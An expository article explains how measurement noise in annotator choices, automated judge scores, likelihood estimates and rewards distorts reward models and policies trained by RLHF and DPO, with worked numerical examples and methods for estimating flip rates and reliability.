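# How measurement noise in rewards, likelihoods and labels distorts learned preferences

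## Learning from comparisons and the basics of measurement error

Preference learning trains AI systems on judgments about which of two outputs is better. It is a standard step in making chatbots. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the language model toward the kind of response they pick. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model first learns from these comparisons to score responses as the annotators would, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score well. Every quantity in this process carries measurement error, or noise, which is the difference between its recorded and true values. For example, an annotator might skim and pick the worse answer, or an automated judge might give the same text 7 points on one run and 8 on the next.

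Some of these errors cancel out in a large enough dataset, but *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes a case where they don't. Take three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards (how good a careful annotator would find them) are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators have limited attention and notice some differences more easily than others. At one of the settings Xing considers, they choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority gets every pair right, but a standard reward model trained on equal numbers of each pair ranks B first. Solving its fitting equations at these percentages gives rewards of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. With equal numbers of each pair, the fit has to reproduce each response's overall win rate, and B wins 64% of its comparisons while A wins 60%. B's win rate is higher because annotators spot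 C's faults easily next to B but barely at all next to A. More votes from annotators with the same limited attention would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard description of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference of their rewards. For responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt,

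$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the rewards are 1 and 0, annotators choose $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. Rewards of 11 and 10 give the same probability, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

The Bradley–Terry model already includes noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive it from one set of assumptions, in which each annotator sees the true reward of each response plus a personal bias and picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula; if the difference is Gaussian, the result is the older Thurstone model. This kind of noise averages out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment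 with 300,000 labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless counterparts. The scaling trend was the same as without noise, though slightly less tight, and the paper's theory predicts that the trend begins at a larger number of comparisons. The problem in Xing's example comes from noise that the Bradley–Terry formula does not describe.

Training a reward model means choosing the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

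$$L(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Suppose 100 annotators compare $y_1$ with $y_2$ and 73 choose $y_1$. The loss is smallest at a reward gap of $\log(73/27)$, or 0.99. In practice, a response in a training set typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with a public leaderboard on which 130 chatbots went through more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each chatbot on average. With so little data on each response, a reward model has to use features to generalize from one response to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it is a logistic regression on feature differences. This is useful because statisticians have long studied how measurement error affects regressions.

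The reward model then supplies the target for the policy, the language model under training. Chasing reward alone would pull the policy toward strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little, so the objective includes a KL penalty, a charge with weight $\beta$ for how far the policy's distribution moves from that of a fixed earlier model, the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

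Here KL is the average, over responses from $\pi$, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula back in: the objective becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and since a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the result as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

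Suppose the reference policy gives $y_1$ probability 0.4 and $y_2$ probability 0.6, the rewards are again 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weights are $0.4\times e^{2}=2.96$ and $0.6\times 1=0.6$, so the optimal policy produces $y_1$ 83% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it would produce $y_1$ more than 99.99% of the time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution around: if $\pi$ is the optimal policy for some reward, then that reward must be $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus $\beta\log Z$. The second term is the same for every response to a prompt and drops out of any difference between two of them. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a loss in the policy alone:

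$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

In the two-response example, we can recover the reward gap from the optimal policy, but not the individual rewards. At that policy, $\log(0.83/0.4)$ is 0.73 and $\log(0.17/0.6)$ is −1.27. The difference is 2.00, and multiplying it by $\beta=0.5$ gives the reward gap of 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) applies the same inversion to the choices of an engine owner who can keep the engine or replace it. The inversion returns true rewards of 1.0 and −0.5 as 0.24 and −1.26. Both are 0.76 too low, so the gap between them is still 1.5.

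DPO also depends on annotators disagreeing. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, each comparison is weighted by how wrongly the current policy orders the pair. At a reward gap of 1, each vote for $y_1$ widens the gap with weight 0.27, and each vote for $y_2$ narrows it with weight 0.73. Since 73% of the votes are for $y_1$ and 27% are for $y_2$, these effects cancel and training settles at this gap. If every annotator chose $y_1$, nothing in the loss would stop the gap from growing. The frequency of minority votes therefore sets the size of the learned reward gap, and anything that changes this frequency also changes the gap.

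### Measurement error with one predictor

The simplest setting in which noise causes a predictable bias is a straight-line regression with one predictor. Let $X$ be the true helpfulness of a response and let $Y=a+bX+e$ be an outcome such as user satisfaction, where $e$ is everything else that affects $Y$. $X$ is unobserved, so the dataset contains a judge's score $W=X+U$ instead, where the error $U$ has mean zero and is independent of $X$ and $e$. This is called classical error, and it makes $W$ vary more than $X$.

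Least squares estimates the slope as the covariance of $W$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $W$. The error $U$ has nothing to do with $Y$, so the covariance is still $b\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$. The variance of $W$, however, is $\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(U)$. The estimate therefore settles on

$$b\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(U)}.$$

The factor $\lambda$ is the reliability of the score, the share of its variance that comes from the true quantity. The shrinking of the slope toward zero is called attenuation. With a true variance of 4, an error variance of 1 and a true slope of 0.5, the reliability is 0.8 and the estimated slope is 0.4. Scoring ten times as many responses in the same way makes the estimate more precise, but it still centers on 0.4. Scoring each response twice, with independent errors, and averaging the two scores halves the error variance,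 which raises the reliability to 0.89 and the estimated slope to 0.44.

Anyone who knows $\lambda$ can undo the damage by dividing, since 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. (The one-variable correction printed in Nghiem, Byrd and Potgiter (2018), *Estimation in linear errors-in-variables models with unknown error distribution*, multiplies by $\lambda$ instead, which would shrink the slope a second time, to 0.32.)

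Regression output gives little hint of attenuation. *Does Timing Matter?* (Sherlock, Boon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 data points with a true slope of 1 and a reliability of 0.8. The noisy predictor gave a slope of 0.84 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.96, which excludes the true value. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the estimated slope was consistently too low, yet the intervals were not drastically wider than those from error-free data. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the belief that large samples make up for measurement error among five myths in epidemiology. A larger sample can restore lost precision, although this may take 50 times the data or more when reliability is low, but it does not remove the bias.

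In Berkson error, the error $U$ is independent of the recorded value $W$, rather than of the true value $X$ as in classical error. Then $X=W+U$, and the true values vary more than the recorded ones. This happens when the recorded value is a group average. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* uses the example of islands contaminated after a nuclear accident, where researchers give every inhabitant the average dose for the island. The counterpart in preference learning would be to give each response the average rating of the chatbot that wrote it. Substituting into the regression gives $Y=a+bW+(bU+e)$, where the new error term is unrelated to $W$, so least squares still estimates $b$ without bias, but with more scatter around the line. In the simulations by Sherlock and colleagues, slopes under Berkson error stayed centered on the true value and the confidence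 intervals widened. Regression calibration, which replaces a noisy measurement with the expected true value given that measurement, works for a linear slope because it converts classical error into Berkson error.

Random error in the outcome also does not bias a linear slope. If the satisfaction ratings $Y$ carry random error unrelated to the predictor, that error becomes part of $e$. Attenuation, which pulls a model's predictions toward the middle, comes purely from error in the inputs and persists even with perfect labels and perfectly balanced data. When input error overwhelms the signal, the model predicts the mean for everything. According to *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), researchers sometimes mistakenly blame this pull on noisy labels or too little training data at the extremes.

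These results are exact for linear regression with a single predictor. They hold less well for reward learning, which is a logistic regression, usually with many predictors. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* notes that in logistic regression the factor $\lambda$ holds only approximately, when the effect is small to moderate or the error is small. The approximation was still useful in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), where noisy stand-ins for users' preferences shrank the estimated effects by 12 to 19 percent. Dividing by the reliability worked well enough for the main analysis, although it may over-correct where the outcome is more strongly nonlinear. Measurement error does not always shrink effects, and van Smeden and colleagues point out that it can bias an effect in either direction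 if it depends on the outcome or affects another predictor that the analysis controls for.

### Curved functions and the Jensen gap

Error in the outcome is harmless only as long as the outcome enters the calculation in a straight line. A curved function of a noisy quantity is, on average, different from the same function of the average. The difference is the Jensen gap, and a second-order expansion gives its approximate size. Let $Z$ be a noisy quantity with mean $\mu$. Near the mean,

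$$f(Z)\approx f(\mu)+f'(\mu)(Z-\mu)+\tfrac12 f''(\mu)(Z-\mu)^2.$$

Take the average of both sides. The middle term vanishes, because $Z-\mu$ averages to zero, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(Z)]-f(\mu)\approx\tfrac12 f''(\mu)\,\mathrm{Var}(Z),$$

half the curvature times the variance. Functions that bend upward turn noise into an upward bias, and functions that bend downward do the opposite. The leftover error depends on the third derivative and on how skewed the noise is, so, as *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (2026) observes, the approximation is better when the noise is symmetric.

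The two responses from the earlier example have rewards 1 and 0 and reference probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, with $\beta=0.5$. If the recorded reward of $y_1$ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, it is right on average, but the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ that multiplies the reference probability of $y_1$ is either 2.7 or 20.1. These average to 11.4, while the true reward gives 7.4. The gap is 4.0, and the expansion gives 3.7. The probability of $y_1$ under the resulting policy is 64% when the recorded reward is 0.5 and 93% when it is 1.5. These average to 79%, while the true reward gives 83%. The same noise therefore raises the average factor and lowers the average probability, because the exponential curves upward, while the probability, a logistic function of the reward, curves downward once it is above one half. To interpret a claim that noise in the rewards "inflates" or "deflates" a quantity, one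 needs to know which function relates the noisy reward to that quantity.

The choice of loss function alone can create a Jensen gap. Tinits and Mann (2025), in *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training*, study programs that learn to remove grain from computer-generated images using training targets that are also grainy. This works with a squared-error loss because the best prediction is the average target, and the grain averages to zero. A variant of the loss divides the squared error by the square of the prediction to keep very bright pixels from dominating. The best prediction is then too bright by roughly the variance of the grain divided by the true brightness, and training on more images does not remove this bias. Treating the denominator as a constant when computing gradients does.

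### Where noise enters preference learning

Noise can enter the formulas above through the choices, the scores used in fitting, the policy's likelihoods and the reward being optimized.

The choices are the outcome in the Bradley–Terry regression, and each has only two possible values. If the true choice is $y_1$, any error must go toward $y_2$, so the error depends on the truth. The linear regression result that errors in the outcome only add scatter therefore does not carry over.

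Scores used in fitting a reward, such as a judge's rating of helpfulness or an estimate of what the user wanted, act as predictors, so attenuation applies to errors in them. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyze a learner that must infer the hidden state of the world (a user's goals, for instance) with an imperfect model before fitting a Bradley–Terry reward. Their bound on the reward error has one part that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and another, caused by the faulty inferences, that remains. The bound also includes a contribution from the regularization that keeps the fit stable.

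The DPO loss uses the policy's likelihoods as if they were known exactly. A language model that writes one token at a time can compute them exactly, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps, provide only estimates, typically of a substitute called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Because $\log\sigma$ is curved, noise in these estimates biases the loss, an effect known as a Jensen gap.

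Finally, noise in the reward affects the policy, because optimization favors responses with high rewards, including rewards that are high by mistake. The KL penalty, which Rawat describes as keeping the policy from exploiting such inaccuracies, only partly prevents this. An error of $\delta$ in a response's reward multiplies its odds under the optimal policy by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. If two responses deserve the same reward and are equally likely under the reference policy, but one scores 0.2 too high, then at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy produces the overrated one 7.4 times as often.

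## Finding where the noise enters and how large it is

A single recorded score or choice does not show how large its error is. Estimating the error requires measuring the same thing again and comparing the results. Repeats reveal only errors that change between measurements, so the choice of what to repeat determines which errors can be detected.

| What to repeat | Error that shows up | Error that stays hidden |
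|---|---|---|
| One annotator judges the same pair again some days later | Lapses and passing moods | Lasting habits, such as favoring long answers |
| Several annotators judge the same pair | Lapses, plus differences in values and in reading the instructions | Mistakes that everyone makes |
| An automated judge scores the same response with new random seeds | Randomness in generating the verdict | The judge's lasting biases |
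| A diffusion model estimates the ELBO of the same response with new random draws | Randomness of the draws | The gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood |

### Splitting the variance of repeated scores

Suppose a judge scores every response twice, giving $W_1=X+U_1$ and $W_2=X+U_2$, with independent errors of equal variance. The true quality $X$ cancels out of the difference $W_1-W_2$, so the mean squared difference is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(U)$. Subtracting $\mathrm{Var}(U)$ from the variance of a single score gives $\mathrm{Var}(X)$. If the mean squared difference is 2 and single scores have a variance of 5, the error variance is 1, the true variance is 4 and the reliability is $4/5=0.8$. The correlation between the two sets of scores also estimates the reliability.

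Averaging $k$ independent repeats divides the error variance by $k$, which raises the reliability to

$$\lambda_k=\frac{k\lambda}{1+(k-1)\lambda}.$$

Averaging four repeated measurements raises reliability from 0.8 to 0.94, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the ratings of any two of nine annotators correlated at 0.967 on average. The formula predicts a reliability of 0.996 for the average of all nine, matching the reported value. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, split its human labels into random halves, compared the aggregate preferences, and found a reliability of about 0.97. A reward model usually trains on one label per pair, which is far noisier than these aggregates.

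Reliability also depends on which responses the judge scores. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models score the same responses 50 times each. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for one model and 0.77 for the other, and by the formula, averaging five scores would raise these to 0.87 and 0.94. But Yagubyan had deliberately picked good responses, with average scores above 9 out of 10, so their true quality varied little. The error had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which would give a reliability of 0.92 on responses whose true quality had a standard deviation of 2 points. A reliability measured on one set of responses therefore shouldn't be assumed for a training set with a different spread of quality.

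With several judges and several runs of each, the error splits further. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays three times each. Differences between essays on the same prompt made up 56.7% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from some judges being harsher than others overall, 14.3% from judges disagreeing about particular essays, and 7.8% from one judge varying between runs. (The essay prompts accounted for the small remainder.)

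If one judge scores both essays in a comparison, its overall harshness cancels out. The reliability of the comparison is then 56.7 / (56.7 + 14.3 + 7.8), or 72%. Ten runs of the same judge would raise it only to 79%, because repeats reduce only the 7.8% component. One run from each of ten judges would raise it to 96%. This reliability measures only agreement with what such judges have in common, which may be wrong. The judges' scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, although noise in the human scores partly explains the low correlation.

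The same arithmetic works for likelihoods. Suppose four estimates of one response's ELBO are −212, −208, −210 and −214. Their variance is 6.7, and averaging all four would cut the error variance to 1.7. The DPO loss combines four ELBOs. At $\beta=0.1$, using a single estimate of each, with independent errors, would give the reward gap an error with a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is large compared with a true gap of 1.

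### From agreement to a flip rate

Choices need a different calculation, because an error in a choice can only reverse it. Let $\epsilon$ be the flip rate, the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the true one, and suppose two annotators make such errors independently at the same rate. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $a=(1-\epsilon)^2+\epsilon^2$. Rearranging gives

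$$2a-1=(1-2\epsilon)^2,\qquad \epsilon=\frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

At 73% agreement, $2a-1$ is 0.46 and its square root is 0.68, so the flip rate is about 16%. The disagreement rate of 27% is much higher because a mistake by either annotator can cause a disagreement.

Disagreement rates and flip rates are easy to confuse. An early survey of noise rates in Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, reported 20 to 40% noise in most preference data and 19 to 37% in human labels on the benchmark MT-Bench. The 19% looks like a disagreement rate, since Yagubyan cites 81% agreement among MT-Bench's human evaluators. Under the formula, 81% agreement corresponds to a flip rate of 11%.

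Many studies report a chance-corrected statistic, such as Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When two options each win about half the time, the statistic roughly equals $2a-1$, so it can be used directly in the formula.

The formula overstates error when many pairs are close calls. Imagine that 54% of pairs are pure toss-ups and that annotators agree on all the others. They agree on half of the toss-ups by luck, which makes 73% in total, and the formula again gives a flip rate of 16%, although nobody has made a mistake. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for these split votes, so treating them as flips would count the same noise twice. (If the toss-ups did have right answers that annotators couldn't see, the average flip rate would be 27%, and the formula would understate it.)

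Repeated votes can reveal this kind of mixture. In Yagubyan's pairwise tests, a judge's verdict departed from its own majority in 13.6% of runs. A majority of three runs matched the judge's long-run verdict 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. Three runs would have been enough for 95% if every question had the same 13.6% rate. The instability was concentrated in about half of the questions, where the departure rate averaged 23.6%, against 2.9% in the rest.

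Differences in values inflate the estimate too. If 60% of annotators want short answers, 40% want thorough ones and all of them record their wishes perfectly, two annotators agree 52% of the time and the formula gives a flip rate of 40%. Asking the same people twice separates values from error. Let $a_w$ be the agreement of annotators with themselves, $a_b$ the agreement between different annotators, and $v$ the probability that two annotators truly prefer the same response. If flips are independent, then

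$$2a_w-1=(1-2\epsilon)^2,\qquad 2a_b-1=(1-2\epsilon)^2(2v-1).$$

When annotators agree with themselves 80% of the time and with each other 68% of the time, the flip rate is 11% and two annotators share an underlying preference on 80% of pairs. Estimating the flip rate from the 68% alone would give 20%. People may remember their first answer or repeat the same misreading, which makes the error look smaller than it is.

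### Measured disagreement and inconsistency

People can be fairly inconsistent even about responses written for them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared chatbot responses to their own queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, which corresponds to a flip rate of 20% per judgment. Agreement was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Close calls would produce this pattern, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Consistency can be much higher. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the meaning and form of response pairs on a five-point scale, then later rated pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one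 point of the first.

Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the task. Three raters comparing dementia-care dialogue in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reached an alpha of 0.59 on 400 pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, with an alpha of 0.12. The formula would give a flip rate of 33%, but people may disagree because they find different arguments persuasive, not because their labels are noisy.

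Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators comes from ties. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.47 for five annotators on 120 answer pairs, after excluding a sixth annotator who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements, one annotator declared a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. Using 0.47 and 0.68 as rough approximations in the formula gives flip rates of 16% and 9%, respectively.

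Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked whether annotators rated similar prompts consistently. In PRISM, 20% of the pairs of ratings they compared differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, 36% did. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Some of the similar prompts in PluriHarms really did differ in how harmful they were, so these percentages are not flip rates.

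A bigger worry is that the less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators at random would also flip some majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models, so the 18.6% measures how much the labels depend on which annotators are counted, not how many labels were wrong.

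Automatic error detectors can produce noise estimates very different from those based on repeated measurements. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, which uses a trained model's predictions to flag labels that may be wrong, on five preference datasets. It flagged from 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.8% in SHP. The SHP figure can't be a rate of random flips, because every model would then disagree with at least about 48% of the labels, and Gao and colleagues list a reward model that disagreed with only 26.3%. Flagged labels are better treated as candidates for a second look.

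### Error rates from three or more raters

Developers often score an automated judge against one human's labels. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, this measures agreement with that human, not the judge's error rate. If the judge is wrong on 10% of pairs, the human is wrong on 16%, and their errors are independent, the two agree on 77% of pairs, so the judge appears to be wrong on 23%.

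For two raters with different flip rates, the earlier formula becomes $2a_{12}-1=(1-2\epsilon_1)(1-2\epsilon_2)$. This is one equation with two unknowns, so a pair of raters is not enough unless one of the rates is known. A third rater supplies two more equations and only one more unknown:

$$(1-2\epsilon_1)^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so rater 1 has a flip rate of 10%. The same calculation gives 20% for rater 2 and 30% for rater 3. These estimates require knowing that rater 1 does better than chance, but not the correct answer for any pair.

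*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) treats the general case, in which a rater's error rate may differ between the two possible true answers. Three raters have six error rates, and the share of cases with each true answer is a seventh unknown. The eight possible vote patterns give seven independent frequencies, which are enough to solve for the unknowns but leave none to test the assumptions. With four raters there are 15 independent frequencies and nine unknowns, which leaves six frequencies to test the assumptions.

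This method assumes that the raters' errors are independent once the true answer is known. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs, but half of these errors come from a blind spot they share. They then agree 82% of the time, and the formula gives a flip rate of 10% instead of 20%. Adding judges with the same blind spot doesn't help, and the extra checks may not catch the problem. If all the judges respond to how impressive an answer looks, with independent errors, every check passes even though the method has recovered their error rates for judging impressiveness.

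Language models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula $n/(1+(n-1)\bar\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation, these ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right more often, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine models' judgments of whether one sentence follows from another with the majority of 100 human labels. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Accuracy-weighted voting and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates error rates from patterns of votes,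 recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Egami and Shin weaken the assumption by letting error rates depend on features of the text, such as its difficulty, so that raters may share errors caused by those features. They also suggest treating models from one family as a single rater and including humans who haven't seen the models' labels. In a test on 1,412 online complaints labeled by three language models, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the benchmark value 86% of the time, compared with 15 to 57% for intervals that took any one model's labels as correct. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that if the errors may depend on each other in any way, vote patterns can only give bounds on the error rates. The alternative is to collect some trusted labels.

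### Telling random error from systematic error

The simplest test is to swap the order of the responses. Suppose a judge picks $y_1$ in 80% of runs when it comes first and in 60% when it comes second. Random error alone would give about the same rate in both orders, so the 20-point gap comes from position, and averaging the two rates to 70% balances it out. More runs with $y_1$ first would still give 80%.

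The order of the responses has to vary independently of any other difference between them. One of Yagubyan's judges, GPT-4o-mini, favored response A on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for whichever response comes first. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote every response A, so the judge may partly have been favoring its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

A second test rewords the instructions or the item without changing the meaning. Wording is a source of noise if results change more between wordings than between repeats of one wording. Two versions of Yagubyan's judging prompt produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, although each majority came from only 20 runs, so some of the changes could be chance in close cases. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small design choices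 such as prompt wording and the choice of model moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points when LLMs labeled business texts. They recommend repeating the labeling across runs, prompts and models together. People are also sensitive to wording. One annotator in the study by Ghafouri and colleagues rated the harm of a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another.

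The third test is whether errors correlate with a feature of the responses. Careful annotators relabel a random sample, and a regression then relates the direction of each error to the two responses' topic, style or difference in length. This test is worth repeating for each new model because a judge's error rates can depend on the responses it evaluates, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against assuming that error rates measured on one system apply to another.

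Camuffo and colleagues stress that errors related to a variable of interest bias the results even if average accuracy is high. Suppose length has nothing to do with quality, so that the longer response is better half the time. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, the longer response still wins half the time. If 5% are wrong and every error favors the longer response, it wins 55% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to length alone gives longer responses a bonus of $\log(55/45)$, or 0.20.

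## Random errors in annotators' choices

The simplest errors affect every comparison equally and favor neither response. The better response still wins most of its votes, but random errors bring the votes closer to an even split. Because a Bradley–Terry fit infers the size of a reward gap from how lopsided the votes are, the learned gaps are too small. Which gaps shrink most depends on whether annotators misjudge the gap or record the opposite of what they prefer.

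### Misjudged gaps

Suppose careful annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward gap $\Delta$. Hurried annotators perceive $\Delta+U$ instead, where $U$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $v$. They choose the better response with probability $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta+U)]$, which has no exact formula. A standard approximation replaces the logistic curve $\sigma(t)$ with the Gaussian cumulative curve $\Phi(t\sqrt{\pi/8})$, which has the same slope at zero. Averaging a Gaussian curve over Gaussian noise only stretches it, here by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$. Converting back gives

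$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta+U)]\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

The fit therefore divides every gap by about the same number. With $v=4.5$ the divisor is 1.66, so a gap of 0.5 becomes 0.30 and a gap of 3 becomes 1.80. (At very large gaps the formula overstates the shrinkage. It turns a gap of 5 into 3.0, while numerical integration gives 3.3.)

In linear regression, random error in the outcome goes into the residual variance, but the Bradley–Terry model has no separate residual variance. It fixes the annotators' noise at that of a standard logistic distribution, so any extra noise makes the learned rewards smaller. The rewards are in effect measured in units of the annotators' inconsistency. If one reward model is trained on choices from more careful annotators than another, the two models are on different scales even if they otherwise agree.

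### Flipped choices

Now suppose annotators judge the gap correctly but record the wrong response with probability $\epsilon$, for instance by misclicking. The recorded share of votes for $y_1$ is

$$q=(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)+\epsilon\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))=\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta),$$

and the fit learns a gap of $\log(q/(1-q))$. However large the true gap is, $q$ stays below $1-\epsilon$, which caps the learned gap at $\log((1-\epsilon)/\epsilon)$.

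With a flip rate of 0.2 and a true gap of 3, careful annotators prefer $y_1$ 95.3% of the time, but the recorded labels favor it only 77.2% of the time, so the fitted gap is 1.22. With a true gap of 0.5, the share favoring $y_1$ falls from 62.2% to 57.3%, and the fitted gap is 0.30. The flips therefore shrink the larger gap by 59% and the smaller one by 41%.

| True gap | Learned at $\epsilon=0.1$ | Learned at $\epsilon=0.2$ | Learned at $\epsilon=0.4$ |
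|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| Cap | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Very small gaps shrink by the factor $1-2\epsilon$. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* summarizes a result from econometrics that agrees with this. When errors are unrelated to the predictors, a predictor's effect on the recorded probability falls short of its true effect in proportion to the sum of the two error rates, which is $2\epsilon$ here.

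Even rare flips matter when some preferences are strong. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) reports simulations in which misrecording as few as 2% of outcomes caused substantial bias. In the formula above, a flip rate of 2% shrinks a gap of 3 to 2.66 and caps every gap at 3.9.

We can distinguish the two kinds of noise using pairs with an obvious answer. Gaussian noise with $v=4.5$ and flips at a rate of 0.2 have nearly the same effect on pairs of similar quality. But if one response is gibberish, annotators who only misjudge the difference in quality almost never choose it, while annotators who randomly flip their choices still record it 20% of the time.

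### The effect on the policy

The optimal policy depends on rewards only through $r/\beta$, so dividing every reward by 1.66 has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 1.66. The policy stays closer to the reference policy than it should. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by looking at the resulting policy will undo this without knowing the noise was there.

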